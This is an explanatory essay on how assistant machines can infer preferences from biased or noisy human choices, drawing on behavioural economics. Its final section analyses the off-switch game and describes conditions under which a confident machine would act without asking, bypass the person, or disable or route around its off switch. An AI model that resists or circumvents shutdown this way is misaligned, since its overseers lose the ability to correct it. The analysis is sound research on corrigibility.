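People seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain and avoid it when they have a small chance of a loss, as people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance do. When the probabilities are high, they avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of this pattern.

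The weights also allow Allais's choices. Expected utility rules them out because five million would have to be worth less than 1.1 times as much as one million in the first choice, and more than that in the second. With a k of 0.61, the first limit rises to about 1.47 and the second falls to about 1.05, so anyone who values five million at between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as one million will make both choices. But the exponent of 0.88 implies a ratio of 4.1, far outside this range. That exponent came from gambles over at most $400 and evidently doesn't apply to millions.

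Tversky and Kahneman also tested the rival explanation that people dislike regret. They offered 156 money managers choices like Allais's, with payoffs that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. Because both options in each pair depended on the same events, regret theory implied that the managers would ignore whatever the options had in common. Yet 53% showed Allais's pattern, which prospect theory allows.

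Prospect theory is an awkward extension of the old model. Even without loss aversion or distorted probabilities, people in it still care about gains and losses rather than total wealth, and the researcher has to decide what counts as a gain. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin later added gains and losses to ordinary utility, with a weight that can be set to zero to recover the old model.

### Attitudes to risk or difficult sums

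The original findings have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts Kahneman and Tversky had drawn between answers. Individuals and countries still differed, so the study supports the direction of people's choices more strongly than it supports using one set of parameters for everyone.

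Replicating a result also doesn't show why people choose as they do. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Ryan Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and "mirrors" of them, which paid the lottery's average outcome for certain, so that valuing a mirror required arithmetic but involved no risk. Participants valued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, overvaluing them when the matching lottery had a small chance of winning and undervaluing them when it had a large one. Oprea argues that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from finding the problem hard.

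Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied in a comment that most participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Participants who made no such errors valued the mirrors almost correctly, but their valuations of the lotteries still showed the pattern that prospect theory describes. Some participants may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries. These results weaken Oprea's conclusion considerably, though people who misread instructions in an experiment may also misread a mortgage contract.

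Rabin had been sceptical of explanations based on complexity long before this, because people get many equally complex things right. He thought many errors happen because the wrong answer is tempting. For example, it takes little calculation to see that a diet will be as hard to start tomorrow as today.

The dispute matters to a helper for the same reason it matters whether a coffee-lover's cup of tea is a passing taste or a mistake. If the students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 because they like long shots, a robot shopping for one of them should buy the ticket at $10. If they valued it that highly because they found the sum difficult, the robot should do the sum and tell the student the answer.

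### Adding biases to reward learning

In the 2016 lectures, Rabin discussed an investor who trades constantly and retires $200,000 poorer as a result. Rabin would describe this person as wanting more money but holding mistaken beliefs about trading. A machine that treated every choice as rational would misread the investor, as it would the losing chess player.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built an alternative that allowed for false beliefs and a form of present bias. In one example, a simulated person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. Another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where they started. Someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there, so the route is evidence of temptation. A person who foresaw the temptation would have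 taken a longer route that avoided the shop. The program could infer preferences from such routes, and its explanations resembled those that human observers gave. It had to be given the map, the possible kinds of bias and the effect of each on a plan.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, modelled the conflict as one between a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one, each with its own reward function. A doughnut has a reward of 1 under the fast process and −1 under the slow one, while a kale smoothie has rewards of 0 and 1. The person maximises the slow reward minus a penalty for self-control, which is proportional to the fast reward they give up.

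If that cost is 3 per unit, the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the person eats the doughnut. Now suppose the person is ordering for tomorrow, and the fast process halves the value of anything a day away while the slow one does not discount. The smoothie is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the doughnut −1, so the person orders the smoothie. Present bias produces the same reversal, but two-process models can also describe choices involving risk or generosity.

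Peysakhovich showed that standard inverse reinforcement learning could badly misjudge such a person's goals and recommend changes that left them worse off. An adapted version recovered the goals, but this required assuming how the two processes combine. Calling them the person's "true" goals also requires assuming that the slow process's goals are the right ones.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard but sometimes eats them. A robot that took each lapse at face value might helpfully move the biscuits to the kitchen table. Smitha Milli analysed this with an economic model that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001. A person first chooses a menu of options, then chooses an item from it while facing temptation. The value of a menu A is

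U(A) = max over x in A of [c(x) + t(x)] − max over x in A of t(x),

where c(x) is how much the person values an item on reflection and t(x) is how tempting it is. If nothing is tempting, only the best item matters, and a longer menu is never worse.

Suppose salad has a reflective value of 2 and no temptation, while cake has a reflective value of 0 and a temptation of 1. A menu with only salad is worth 2. With both on the menu, the person still eats the salad, because its reflective value and temptation add up to 2 and the cake's add up to 1. But the menu is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, because resisting the cake takes effort. A robot that watched only what the person ate would see salad every time and could not tell that they would like the cake removed.

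Milli proved the general result that the items people consume do not reveal which menus they prefer. The remedy is to ask people to compare menus before temptation arises. With 20 items there are over a million possible menus, but the number of comparisons Milli's method needs grows only in proportion to n² log n for n items, or n log n for an approximate answer. The method works only if the robot knows when the person is free of temptation and the person correctly predicts how they will behave later. The person in Rabin's example, who has a beta of 0.7 but expects it to be 0.9, does not meet the second condition.

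Roboticists have also used prospect theory. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Minae Kwon, Erdem Bıyık and colleagues (2020) gave robots the 1992 version as a model of their human partners. Many people prefer $100 for certain to an 80% chance of $130, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average. In user studies with real people, which are rare in this literature, this model predicted such choices better than noisy rationality did, and robots that used it worked with people more safely and efficiently. But to predict a choice, the robot had to know what each outcome was worth, which a robot in an assistance game has to learn.

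### Measuring the noise

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, had reason to doubt that tau is portable in Rabin's sense, so that a robot could measure it once and use it everywhere. Showing a robot how to do a task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the same person may be much noisier when demonstrating than when comparing. Many earlier studies had set tau to 1 for everything.

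Ghosal and colleagues estimated tau separately for each type of feedback. They gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the tau that best explained the feedback. The robot then learned a new, unknown reward function. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot did much better with the fitted tau than with the default. Fitting tau also helped when the simulated people had biases that the noise formula could not represent, such as shortsightedness. The team also tested the approach with real people.

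Assuming too little noise did more harm than assuming too much, and the drinks example shows why. If a coffee-lover takes tea once by mistake, a robot that started at even odds and has a tau of 1 will think they are 2.7 times as likely to prefer tea as coffee. With a tau of 0.2, it will think they are 148 times as likely. A robot that assumes too much noise will mostly just take longer to learn which drink they prefer.

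The calibration step requires people to pursue a goal that the robot already knows. An experimenter can easily arrange this in a laboratory, for example by asking someone to steer towards blue squares. The step also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

### Inferring the bias while helping

An assistant that meets someone for the first time may have no calibration data. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) presents an assistant that learns a person's reward function and biases together while giving advice. It starts with probabilities over both and updates them each time the person accepts or rejects a suggestion.

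In one test, simulated tourists planned a day out from 100 possible sights. About half had an anchoring bias that stopped them considering adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that did not model this bias could mistake a tourist's refusal of a distant museum for a dislike of museums. After 18 interactions, tourists had better plans with the full assistant, which worked out whether each tourist had the bias, than with any of the rival methods. Most of those methods learned the reward function and then took over the planning. Assistants that assumed that every tourist had the bias, or that none did, also did worse than the full assistant.

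In a second test, simulated shopkeepers managed stock while over- or underestimating demand. They earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. A machine that knew their reward function exactly and made every decision itself earned 187.6. The best of the methods that learned first and then took over earned 165.6. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the fact that people can ignore bad advice, while an automated planner's bad decisions take effect.

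The simulated people followed the same decision rule that the assistant used to interpret them, and only the rule's settings were unknown. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the rule itself is wrong, and they thought a perfect model of a human was unlikely. Their method differs greatly from the economists' in this respect, because Laibson's beta and the parameters of prospect theory have to describe real people. More observation cannot always make up for not knowing the rule, because behaviour alone cannot always separate a person's biases from their goals, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018.

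### A person who is still learning

All of these people know what they want, even if they fail to act on it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. The human in this version of the game is like a visitor from a society without tea or coffee, who doesn't yet know which they prefer.

A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem named after slot machines. A player chooses among several arms that pay out at different unknown rates, and has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The human then sees the payout but the robot never does, so it can learn about rewards only from the human's suggestions.

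If the person already knew their tastes and made only random errors, the robot could pull whichever arm they had suggested most often, and its expected total loss would stay finite however long the game went on. With a person who is still learning, the same policy can fail forever. Suppose someone who knows how much they like tea tries coffee once, gets a bad cup and goes back to tea. The robot sees repeated requests for tea and keeps serving it, so the person never tastes coffee again and neither of them can discover the mistake.

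Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this trap if the person suggests the option with the best record to date more often than any other. The robot occasionally serves something else, so that every option is tried enough to be judged fairly, but it does so less and less often. Eventually it almost always makes the best choice.

They also found that people who learn badly on their own can be the easiest to help. Suppose coffee is good 80% of the time and tea 50% of the time, and someone repeats yesterday's drink if it was good and switches if it was bad. Alone, this person will drink tea on about 29% of days, however much experience they have. But a robot that serves the drinks can infer from each request exactly how yesterday's drink went. If it served coffee and the person now asks for tea, the coffee was bad. The robot can therefore keep a complete record of the rewards and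 do as well as the best possible learner.

The team tested this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, training a robot for each learning strategy. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total payout.

| How the simulated person learned | Robot knew the strategy | Robot assumed they already knew their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
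| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that might plausibly be very good, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The nearly optimal learners had little to gain, and the small loss in the first column comes from imperfect training of the robot. For the other strategies, a robot that knew how the person was learning always helped. A robot that assumed the person already knew their own tastes and made only random errors did worse than no robot in four of the five cases, and in the fifth it helped less than it could have.

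Knowing that the person is learning is not always enough. A robot trained for people who choose each arm in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best left the first group in the table 2.18 worse off. But the robot trained for that first group helped all four kinds of imperfect learner, so one model of learning may sometimes work for several kinds of learner. Chan and colleagues called for research into the strategies that real people use, because everyone in their experiments was simulated and the robot could not be trained without a strategy to simulate.

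## When individual errors cancel out and when they grow

Adding parameters for bias makes a model of a person more accurate. Some conclusions in economics hold without these parameters, because they are true however badly people choose. Others fail even when almost everyone is rational. Economists have worked out several of the conditions that separate these cases. The comparisons with assistance games below are again inferences.

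### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker asked what would happen if shoppers did not compare their options at all. Suppose someone has $100 to divide between coffee and other goods, and every split is equally likely. On average they will spend $50 on coffee, which buys 50 cups at $1 each or 25 cups at $2 each. Demand falls when the price rises, as it would for rational shoppers, simply because the same money buys fewer cups.

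Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that the divisions need not be equally likely. If a is the average share of the budget that goes on coffee, I is the budget and p is the price, then

average purchase = a · I / p.

This falls as p rises, whatever the probabilities behind a, provided that they do not change with the price.

Becker also allowed for a higher price making shoppers poorer. If cups cost $2 and other goods cost $1 each, a shopper with $150 could still afford the old average basket of 50 cups and 50 other goods. Random shoppers with that budget would buy only 37.5 cups on average. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, also describe Becker's opposite case of inert shoppers, who repeat their last purchase if they can. Someone who used to buy 20 cups and 80 other goods buys the same again, for $120,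 but someone who used to buy 80 cups has to cut down, because $150 buys at most 75.

The law of demand therefore holds even if shoppers are not rational. But Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that markets can be said to serve people as well as possible only if shoppers are rational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) makes the related point that Becker's result breaks the link between what people buy and what makes them better off. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that tested rational choice against the hypothesis that shoppers choose at random, and calls the "as if" defence of rationality weak.

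Peck's formula shows that the random shoppers' average purchases are exactly those of a rational person who likes to spend half their money on coffee. A robot that saw only the averages would infer that the shoppers have this taste, though they may have quite different tastes or none.

### Traders with no strategy

The economist Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker's shoppers respond to prices but do nothing to set them. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, studied a double auction in which random traders also set the prices. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Six programs bought and six sold, all naming random prices between 1 and 200. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. In one version, no program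 could bid above its value or ask for less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that efficiency was close to 99% both for business students and for the programs that could not make a loss, but no more than about 90% for the unconstrained programs. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the constrained strategy took one line of code, and that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain its success.

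If a buyer values the good at 100 and a seller can supply it for 60, a trade at any price between those figures produces a total gain of 40. Random bidding affects how the two divide the gain, not how large it is. Efficiency falls only if a worthwhile trade fails to happen, or if a buyer who values the good less displaces one who values it more. Such displacement is fairly uncommon, because buyers with higher values tend to bid more. Sunder reports that in a simplified model with an unlimited number of these lower-value buyers, efficiency still does not fall below about 80%.

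Critics have narrowed the claim. Gode and Sunder described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint and therefore part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that an auctioneer can stop people from bidding money they do not have, but does not know what the good is worth to them and so cannot stop them from trading at a loss. A trader who refuses every loss is already rational to some degree. Sunder now also calls the rule a form of individual rationality, though one so weak that it is hard to distinguish from a budget constraint.

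Gjerstad and Shachat also found that the random traders' prices never really settled. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, compared with 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that average prices can be far from the predicted level if supply and demand are not roughly symmetrical. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that refusing losses no longer ensures efficiency if traders cannot keep drawing new random prices.

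Well-designed market rules can still largely replace strategy, as long as traders know what the item is worth to them. Competing bids in the auction help separate the best trades from the merely acceptable ones. The human in the basic assistance game also knows what each option is worth to them but has no competitors, so if they are a satisficer, their choices don't show whether a drink is their favourite or just good enough.

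### Small mistakes with large effects

Other conclusions are much more fragile. In 1985 the economists Akerlof and Yellen showed that mistakes too small to matter to the people who make them can still move a whole economy. The reason is a basic fact about maximums. Let V(x) be a firm's profit if it charges a price x, and let x* be the best price. If the firm gets the price wrong by e, its profit is approximately

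V(x* + e) ≈ V(x*) + V′(x*) · e + ½V″(x*) · e².

The profit curve V(x) is flat at the best price x*, so V′(x*) is zero and a firm that misses this price by a small amount e loses only about ½|V″(x*)| · e² in profit. Other quantities that depend on the price, such as total output, are not usually at a maximum there, and such a quantity Y(x) changes by about Y′(x*) · e.

Suppose the amount of money in an economy falls by 10%. If every firm cut its prices by 10%, people could buy as much as before. If firms leave their prices alone, people buy about 10% less. But a firm whose price is 10% too high might lose only 0.1², or 1%, of its profit by not changing it (taking the constant in front of e² to be 1), so no single firm has much reason to correct its mistake. If the amount of money fell by only 1%, then by the same calculation the firm would lose 0.01% of its profit and sales across the economy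 would drop by 1%.

Akerlof and Yellen applied this argument to firms and workers who are slow to change prices and wages. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* applies it to a competitive economy in which some firms simply hire and produce more when demand rises. That policy costs those firms very little, but it lets changes in demand affect output, which would not happen if every firm were fully rational.

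### Following the crowd or opposing it

How far a mistake spreads also depends on how other people respond to it. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, distinguish strategic complements from strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if one person doing more gives others a reason to do more, and substitutes if it gives them a reason to do less. For example, when one shop raises its prices, its rivals can often gain by raising theirs, but when one firm produces much more, its rivals usually do better by producing less.

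John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in the 1980s that this difference determines how much influence irrational people have. A simple version of the argument, with invented numbers, has a share s of people who always choose e too high. Everyone else responds to the average choice, moving by b for every unit by which it is off. If d is the error in the average, then

d = s·e + (1 − s)·b·d, and so d = s·e / [1 − (1 − s)·b].

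Suppose a quarter of people choose a value that is 10 too high. If nobody responds to anyone else, the average is 2.5 too high. If b is 0.8, the rational majority moves in the same direction as the average, which ends up 6.25 too high. If b is −0.8, the majority moves in the opposite direction, and the average is only about 1.6 too high.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the case where individual errors grow in a laboratory experiment. Groups of four people set prices over many rounds, and each did best by charging more when the others charged more. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 without changing what players could earn in real terms. Players who saw their earnings in real terms adjusted fairly quickly. Those who saw them in nominal terms, as sums of money that bought more when prices were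 low, took much longer and lost about half their income in the meantime.

Few of these players were badly confused themselves. When the experimenters replaced the other three members of a group with computers that responded optimally, prices adjusted quickly with either kind of table. The players had been slow to cut their prices mostly because they expected the others to be slow.

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Tyran and Fehr compared strategic complements with strategic substitutes. Suppose three players in a group of four expect each round's average price to match the last, while the fourth is fully rational. In theory, prices will take 11 rounds to adjust with complements but only 2 with substitutes, compared with 12 in both cases if nobody is rational. The rational player makes little difference with complements because the best reply to slow partners is to adjust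 almost as slowly. With substitutes, the best reply is to overshoot, which quickly pulls the average down.

With substitutes, real players adjusted almost at once, and about 70% went straight to the new equilibrium. Fehr and Tyran suggest that substitutes also make people think harder. A confused player acts very differently from a rational one when actions are substitutes, and loses a lot as a result, whereas with complements the two act alike and the confused player loses little.

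### Limits to arbitrage

Financial markets should be good at correcting mistakes, but only if arbitrageurs can trade enough. Arbitrageurs profit by buying what others undervalue and selling what they overvalue, so their trades and those of the people making the mistakes are strategic substitutes.

Fehr and Tyran describe an experiment by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser in which an asset paid 500 if a firm succeeded and 50 if it failed. Firms succeeded 15% of the time, and an analyst who was right 80% of the time forecast success. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success was 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%, which made the asset worth about 235. Many participants ignored the 15% and thought the chance was 80%, which would make the asset worth 410. The rational traders could sell the few units they owned but could not borrow more to sell, and the price stayed much closer to the mistaken value. In another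 version, the same error led people to undervalue the asset after a forecast of failure. The rational traders in that version had enough cash to buy as much as they wanted, and the price came much closer to the correct value.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave another reason in 1997. Arbitrageurs usually invest other people's money, and their clients judge them on recent results. Suppose a fund buys shares at $80 that are really worth $100. If the price falls to $60, the potential gain rises from 25% to 67%, but the fund has lost a quarter of what it invested in them. Clients who cannot tell a good investment from a bad one may withdraw the rest, and the manager then has to sell the shares at $60 instead of buying more.

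Informed investors sometimes do better by going along with a pricing error than by trading against it. Hoare's Bank knew that shares were overvalued during the South Sea bubble of 1720 but bought them anyway, and it earned more in two years than in the previous twenty. In that situation, the trades of informed and uninformed investors are complements, and the informed investors make the error worse.

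### One person and one machine

In an assistance game, the machine responds to what the human does, so it matters whether their actions are complements or substitutes. The game has no crowd whose errors might offset one another, no auction rules to make up for poor choices, and no rival who profits by taking the other side.

*Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) gives the formal condition. For an action h by the human, an action m by the machine and a smooth reward R, the actions are complements if ∂²R/∂h∂m is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Because the players share one reward, the sign is the same for both. If they are carrying a table and need to walk at the same speed, the reward might be −(h − m)², where h and m are their speeds. The derivative is then 2, so the actions are complements. If the human speeds up by mistake, the machine does best to speed up too.

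When a person and a robot divide up a job, however, the robot can cancel out the person's error. Suppose the person wants eight plates on the table, and theta is that number. The reward is −(h + m − theta)², where h is the number of plates the person lays and m is the number the robot lays. The cross-partial derivative with respect to h and m is now −2, so the actions are substitutes. The person usually lays half the plates but lays only three one evening. A robot that knows theta lays five, so the table still has eight plates.

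But the robot in an assistance game does not know theta. If it knows only that the person usually lays half, it will see three plates, infer that theta is six and lay three more, leaving the table two plates short. If it ignored the person and laid its usual four, the table would be only one short. Learning from the person in effect turns substitutes into complements, because the robot now does less when the person does less. A robot that also remembered earlier evenings would do better, but only to the extent that it relied on them over what it had just seen.

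The shared reward offers some protection against the problem that Akerlof and Yellen found. A firm that sets the wrong price affects people whose interests it was never trying to serve. An assistance game has only one payoff, and near the best pair of actions, a small change to either action barely affects it. If the human errs by e and the machine's response is proportional to e, the loss is still only roughly proportional to e². The robot that misread the three plates caused four times the loss of the robot that ignored them, but halving the person's error would still have cut that loss to a quarter.

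This protection applies only when people can be slightly wrong, which they can't be when choosing between two drinks. In that case, a small change in someone's habits may switch a robot from always serving coffee to always serving tea. Small losses can also add up through repetition. A person has little reason to avoid a mistake that loses them 0.01 on one day, but if the robot copies it every day for a year, they lose 3.65.

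When players need to match each other, they can also settle into a bad routine that no one can improve alone. Fehr and Tyran set up a price game with a good and a bad equilibrium, and groups who saw nominal payoffs ended up in the bad one. Several players tried to lead their group out by setting very low prices, but this was costly and they gave up after a few rounds. When people played with rational computers instead, almost all of them eventually learned to reach the good equilibrium. This is encouraging for anyone designing a patient machine partner, but those computers had the correct payoffs from the start, while a machine in an assistance game has to learn them from the person it is supposed to lead.

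Such a machine is in a similar position to Shleifer and Vishny's fund manager. It gains from correcting the person's mistakes, but it needs the person's trust. A robot that brings coffee to someone who asked for tea may be right about what they like and still lose their trust before they find out it was right.

### Pooling feedback from many people

If one person's errors do not cancel out, a company with robots in many homes can average over its customers, which helps when the errors are random. A coffee-lover with a tau of 1 chooses coffee about 73% of the time. If 25 such coffee-lovers each choose once, independently, the chance that most of them choose coffee is over 99%.

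Now suppose every kitchen has the tea at the front of the cupboard, and this cuts the proportion of coffee-lovers who choose coffee to 40%. The chance that most of the 25 choose coffee is about 15%, and with a thousand people it is practically zero. A robot that followed the majority would do worse than one that copied a single person chosen at random.

The general rule is simple. If each of n people reports theta with a shared bias b and an independent error of standard deviation σ, the average squared error of the pooled estimate is

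b² + σ²/n.

For example, suppose that a badly placed thermostat leads people to set their heating 1 degree too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If a robot uses the average setting as its estimate of the right temperature, its expected squared error is 10 with one person, 1.09 with a hundred and 1.0009 with ten thousand. With ten thousand people, the robot can estimate the average setting to within a few hundredths of a degree, but that setting is still a degree too high.

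People share many errors. In the experiment with the analyst's forecasts, the median estimate was at or very near the mistaken answer in most rounds, even after participants had traded for some time. When Kahneman and Tversky used the same figures in a question about a witness to a taxi accident, the median and the most common answer were both 80%, although the correct answer was 41%. Asking more people would only have made 80% look more certain. People who can see one another's answers may also follow the crowd, and then their errors are no longer independent.

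Varying the surroundings can help when a larger sample does not. If half the kitchens had coffee at the front instead, and 90% of coffee-lovers chose it there, 65% would choose it overall and the majority would be right again. A company could vary the layout on purpose. This works for biases that come from the surroundings and point in different directions in different homes, but not for errors people make wherever they are, such as ignoring the 15%.

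Pooling also hides differences in taste. Peck notes that Becker's random shopper is formally similar to Werner Hildenbrand's model of a large population whose members differ. If half of a company's customers love coffee and half love tea, their pooled choices may look exactly like those of people who are indifferent between the two. A forecaster could treat these cases alike, but a robot that did so would serve half its customers the wrong drink. The company could instead pool its data only to learn how people err, such as how strongly a cupboard's layout sways them, and learn tastes separately in each home. It would first have to decide which patterns in people's choices were errors and which were tastes.

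## How human error affects a machine's willingness to be switched off

An order to stop is also a choice, so a machine that allows for human error might conclude that the order is a mistake. According to the best-known theorem about assistance games, a machine that serves a rational person has no reason to prevent that person from switching it off. Several researchers have tested this theorem by relaxing the assumption of rationality, as economists did with their own theorems. The comparisons with economics below are inferences.

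### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would still resist shutdown if its goal was to serve someone whose preferences it did not fully know.

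In their game, the machine is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, bypassing the person, and the payoff is U.
- It switches itself off, and the payoff is 0.
- It proposes the action and waits. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

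Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing out a stack of old papers. If it does not consult the person, the best it can expect is E[U] or 0, whichever is higher. If it waits, a rational person will let it go ahead only when U is positive, so the payoff will be the higher of U and 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than E[U] or 0 either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

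Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof works for any beliefs, including those of a machine that is almost sure the person wants the papers gone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the reasoning behind a standard result about the value of information. Free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always do what they would have done without it. Here the information is the person's decision, which reveals whether U is positive. If lightning controlled the switch instead and left the machine on with probability q, waiting would be worth q · E[U]. This is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so the machine would gain nothing by waiting.

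The proof assumes that the machine is already trying to maximise the person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a different way to make machines accept correction, calls building such a machine a difficult open problem.

### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose that throwing out the papers is worth +1 with probability p, which is above one half, and −1 otherwise. The person judges wrongly with probability e in either case. The machine's expected payoffs are

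acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
waiting: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Waiting beats acting by (p − e) − (2p − 1) = 1 − p − e, so the machine defers only if e is below 1 − p, that is, only if the person is more likely to be right than the machine is.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good (p) | Highest error rate it tolerates (1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

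The theorem satisfies Simon's principle of continuity, because a machine with any doubt will wait for a person who is close enough to rational. But the more confident the machine is, the closer to rational the person must be, and the machine's confidence tends to rise as it learns. In the drinks example with a tau of 1, after the robot sees the person choose coffee once, it is exactly as likely to be right as the person is, so it has no preference between asking and serving coffee. After the person chooses coffee a second time, the robot is more likely to be right and should stop asking.

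The calculation with the papers assumes that a bad action costs as much as a good one gains. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any beliefs and any error rates. Let a good action gain G on average and a bad one cost L. If the person blocks a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂, waiting beats acting by

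(1 − p)(1 − e₂) · L − p · e₁ · G.

The first term is the harm that the person prevents, and the second is the benefit they block. At p = 0.99, the machine tolerates an error rate of only 1% when the stakes are equal, but about 17% when a bad action does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. If someone is so tired of being asked that they approve everything, both terms are zero. The machine then has no reason to bypass them, but asking them prevents no harm.

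Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noise formula, so the person lets the machine go ahead with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/tau)). The machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting then beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

C is the event that the person overrides what the machine would have done alone. The second term is the loss these overrides would cause if they were unrelated to U, as a lightning strike would be. In the first term, π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action when it is slightly more valuable. The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution, E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)].

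For example, suppose that τ, the level of noise in the human's choices, is 1 and that the machine expects the action to be worth 1. If σ, the standard deviation of the machine's belief about that worth, is 1, then the gain from waiting for the human is Δ = 0.178 − 0.303 = −0.125, so the machine acts without asking. If σ is 2, then Δ = 0.562 − 0.352 = 0.210, so it waits.

If the machine is certain of U, then σ is 0 and the first term disappears. Waiting is then never better than the alternatives, and is as good only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

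A designer could try to preserve deference by making the machine less confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose the right value of p is 0.9 and the person errs 30% of the time. A machine that estimates p at 0.6 will wait, and will earn 0.6 on average instead of the 0.8 it would have earned by acting. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

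### The cost of asking

The original game takes the machine's uncertainty as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the machine learn what the person wants from a record of the person's choices. They proved that if the person's judgement is noisy, the machine will defer only if it is uncertain about the person's utility, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine saw 30 noisy choices and decided whether to act, do nothing or defer to the person. Machines that kept only their best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Machines that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly.

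Benavoli and colleagues also considered what happens if asking carries a penalty. With any penalty, a machine that is certain of the person's utility will never ask, even if the person is perfectly rational. In the example with the papers, a penalty of c changes the condition for waiting to 1 − p − e > c. If an interruption lowers the person's utility by 0.02, a robot that is 99% confident will not ask even someone who never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their off switch should not penalise a machine for consulting them.

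*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, relaxes the assumptions that asking the person carries no penalty, that the person is rational and that the game is played only once. Small changes to any of these assumptions can produce a machine that resists correction. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree, because imperfect behaviour might still prevent the worst outcomes.

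Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the machine might disable the switch, gather information from sources other than the person, and only then decide what to do. For example, the robot could read the papers itself and become so sure of their value that the person's answer would add nothing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts the lack of other sources as a condition of the theorem, along with the machine being well calibrated.

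### Obedience and value

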